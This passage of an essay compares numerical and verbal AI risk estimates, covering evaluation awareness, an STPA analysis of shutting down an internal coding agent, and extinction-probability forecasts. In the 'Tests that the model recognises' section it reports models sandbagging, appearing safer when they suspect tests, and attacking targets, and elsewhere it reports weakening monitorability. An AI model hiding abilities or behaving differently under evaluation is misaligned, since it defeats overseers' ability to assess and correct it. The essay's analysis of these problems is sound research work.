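The ASSURANCE teams often disagreed by much more than 37% about the inputs for an ammonia plant, so a regulator would struggle to prove that any one of the five changes was dishonest.

Advocates of numbers can reply that words are even easier to manipulate. A reviewer can ask why a factor fell from 10% to 6.3%, but could miss the same change if both values were described as "unlikely". This is a good reply if the reviewer can see the evidence and is free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one written judgement for METR, an independent evaluator. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Under those terms, reviewers would also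 have struggled to expose a contrived number.

### Tests that the model recognises

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, unlike a relief valve, which works the same way in a test as in an emergency. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

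This is a sampling problem. Failure-free tests limit the failure probability only for situations like the ones tested, and a model that suspects a test is in a different situation from one that doesn't. If *b* is the share of real tasks in which the model suspects a test, then:

P(harm in use) = b × P(harm if it suspects a test) + (1 − b) × P(harm if it does not)

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without doing anything harmful. If the tests resemble real use, the upper limit on the rate of harm at 95% confidence is about 0.03%. But if the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of those cases, only 400 results come from cases without suspicion, and the limit for those cases is about 0.75%. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, the rate of harm in real use could be as high as about 0.7%, more than 20 times the original limit. Even this figure assumes that the 400 cases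 are typical and that the model stated any suspicion it had.

The 96% figure does not by itself show that the tests were misleading. A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, or it may be just as suspicious in real use. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic scored 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

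Test results can err in either direction. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities or appear safer than they are. But a model might also behave worse in a test because it treats the victims as imaginary. When AISI recreated its July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise against dismissing such results, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it told them, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

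Companies can avoid part of the problem by observing real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Users saw failures that earlier evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This works for harms that are frequent and reversible, but companies cannot wait for several catastrophes to estimate how often they occur. Monitoring may also miss more in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

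### Stopping a coding agent in time

An analyst using STPA can find some dangers without inferring a rate from tests. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses a coding agent internally. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight function, a software engineer and the agent itself. The agent changes the company's code, and the oversight function can shut the agent down. Part of the analysis runs as follows:

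| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's code or infrastructure |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy |
| Constraint | The safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities and autonomy at all times |
| If the constraint fails | The system must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| Unsafe control action | Oversight shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced harmful output |
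| Loss scenarios | Oversight recognises the danger but its procedure is too slow, or the warning arrives late or not at all |

Suppose a warning takes 30 minutes to reach the oversight staff and approval for a shutdown takes another 10, but a harmful change by an AI agent takes effect after 15. The shutdown will be too late every time, even if every person and program does its job perfectly. The company could fix this without estimating how often the agent misbehaves, either by holding changes back until the review is finished or by letting a monitor pause the agent at once.

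Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in published safety policies. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's use before a full audit, but no matching role with authority to restrict it. Calculating a probability of catastrophe would be unlikely to have prompted anyone to look for the missing role. They accept that such a role may exist inside a company without being publicly disclosed.

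Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards, and they did not confirm that the ones they found occur in practice. Their main constraint, that a company's safeguards must match its model's abilities, is also subject to the sampling problem, because the company can't check the match if the model hides some abilities during tests.

### Probabilities of extinction

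Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue against AI risk numbers on separate grounds in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to use past cases, but none are similar enough. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The only remaining option is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of good forecasting.

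Critics argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks for a whole career without anybody noticing. The test questions that PRA analysts use to weight experts would not reveal this exaggeration either.

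Narayanan and Kapoor share Leveson's distrust of such estimates, but while she fears that a low number will lead engineers to leave a hazard uncontrolled, they fear that a high number will lead governments to restrict AI without justification. Their objection is also narrower. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and they allow that forecasts may help companies, but they think a government should be able to justify its restrictions to the people who bear the burden.

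Their argument is strong against a law that relies on a particular probability of extinction, but much weaker against a limit on ransomware damage, which can be estimated from many past cases. The unreliability of extinction estimates also doesn't show that the risk is low. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible, much as Leveson recommends fixing a known flaw without measuring its risk. Such policies are easy to defend when they have few drawbacks, but delaying a useful model by a year has significant ones.

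Whether an expensive measure is adopted depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company must show that its model's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, unreliable estimates prevent the release. If the government must show that the risk is above that limit, they prevent the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, which is a political judgement that the weakness of the forecasts does not settle.

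### Whether releasing a model already accepts a risk

A supporter of numerical limits could grant all these objections and still argue that a company cannot avoid judging the risk, because releasing a model means accepting whatever risk remains. STPA does not remove that judgement, since a company that finds 300 loss scenarios, deals with 280 and releases the model has accepted the other 20.

Suppose a release would bring $2 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the company counts the whole cost, the release is worthwhile only if:

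p × $1 trillion < $2 billion

To justify the release, the company would need to believe that the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is below 0.2%. The calculation does not show that the company believes this or has any evidence for it. Managers may never have considered the question, or may expect a rival to release a similar model anyway. The calculation also does not make estimates of *p* more accurate. The reply therefore establishes that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but not that anybody can measure whether a model meets the limit.

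Companies already express some of these judgements in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment, meaning harmful aims or tendencies that their developers did not intend. Four claims made on different grounds support this rating, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 40%, and that each claim alone would have moved a reader from 50% to that figure. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, together they lower the probability to about 3%. If they all rest on the same assumption, it may stay at 20%. Leveson's question about independence in PRA therefore applies to verbal ratings too, but the ratings don't show how much the answer changes the estimate.

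The case for a written numerical limit is stronger when other people bear the risk. If the company in the example had to pay only $20 billion of the damage, it would profit from the release at any probability below 10%, which is 50 times the 0.2% limit for society as a whole. A company that published a limit of 0.2% would at least reveal whose losses it was counting, even if nobody could yet show that its model met the limit.
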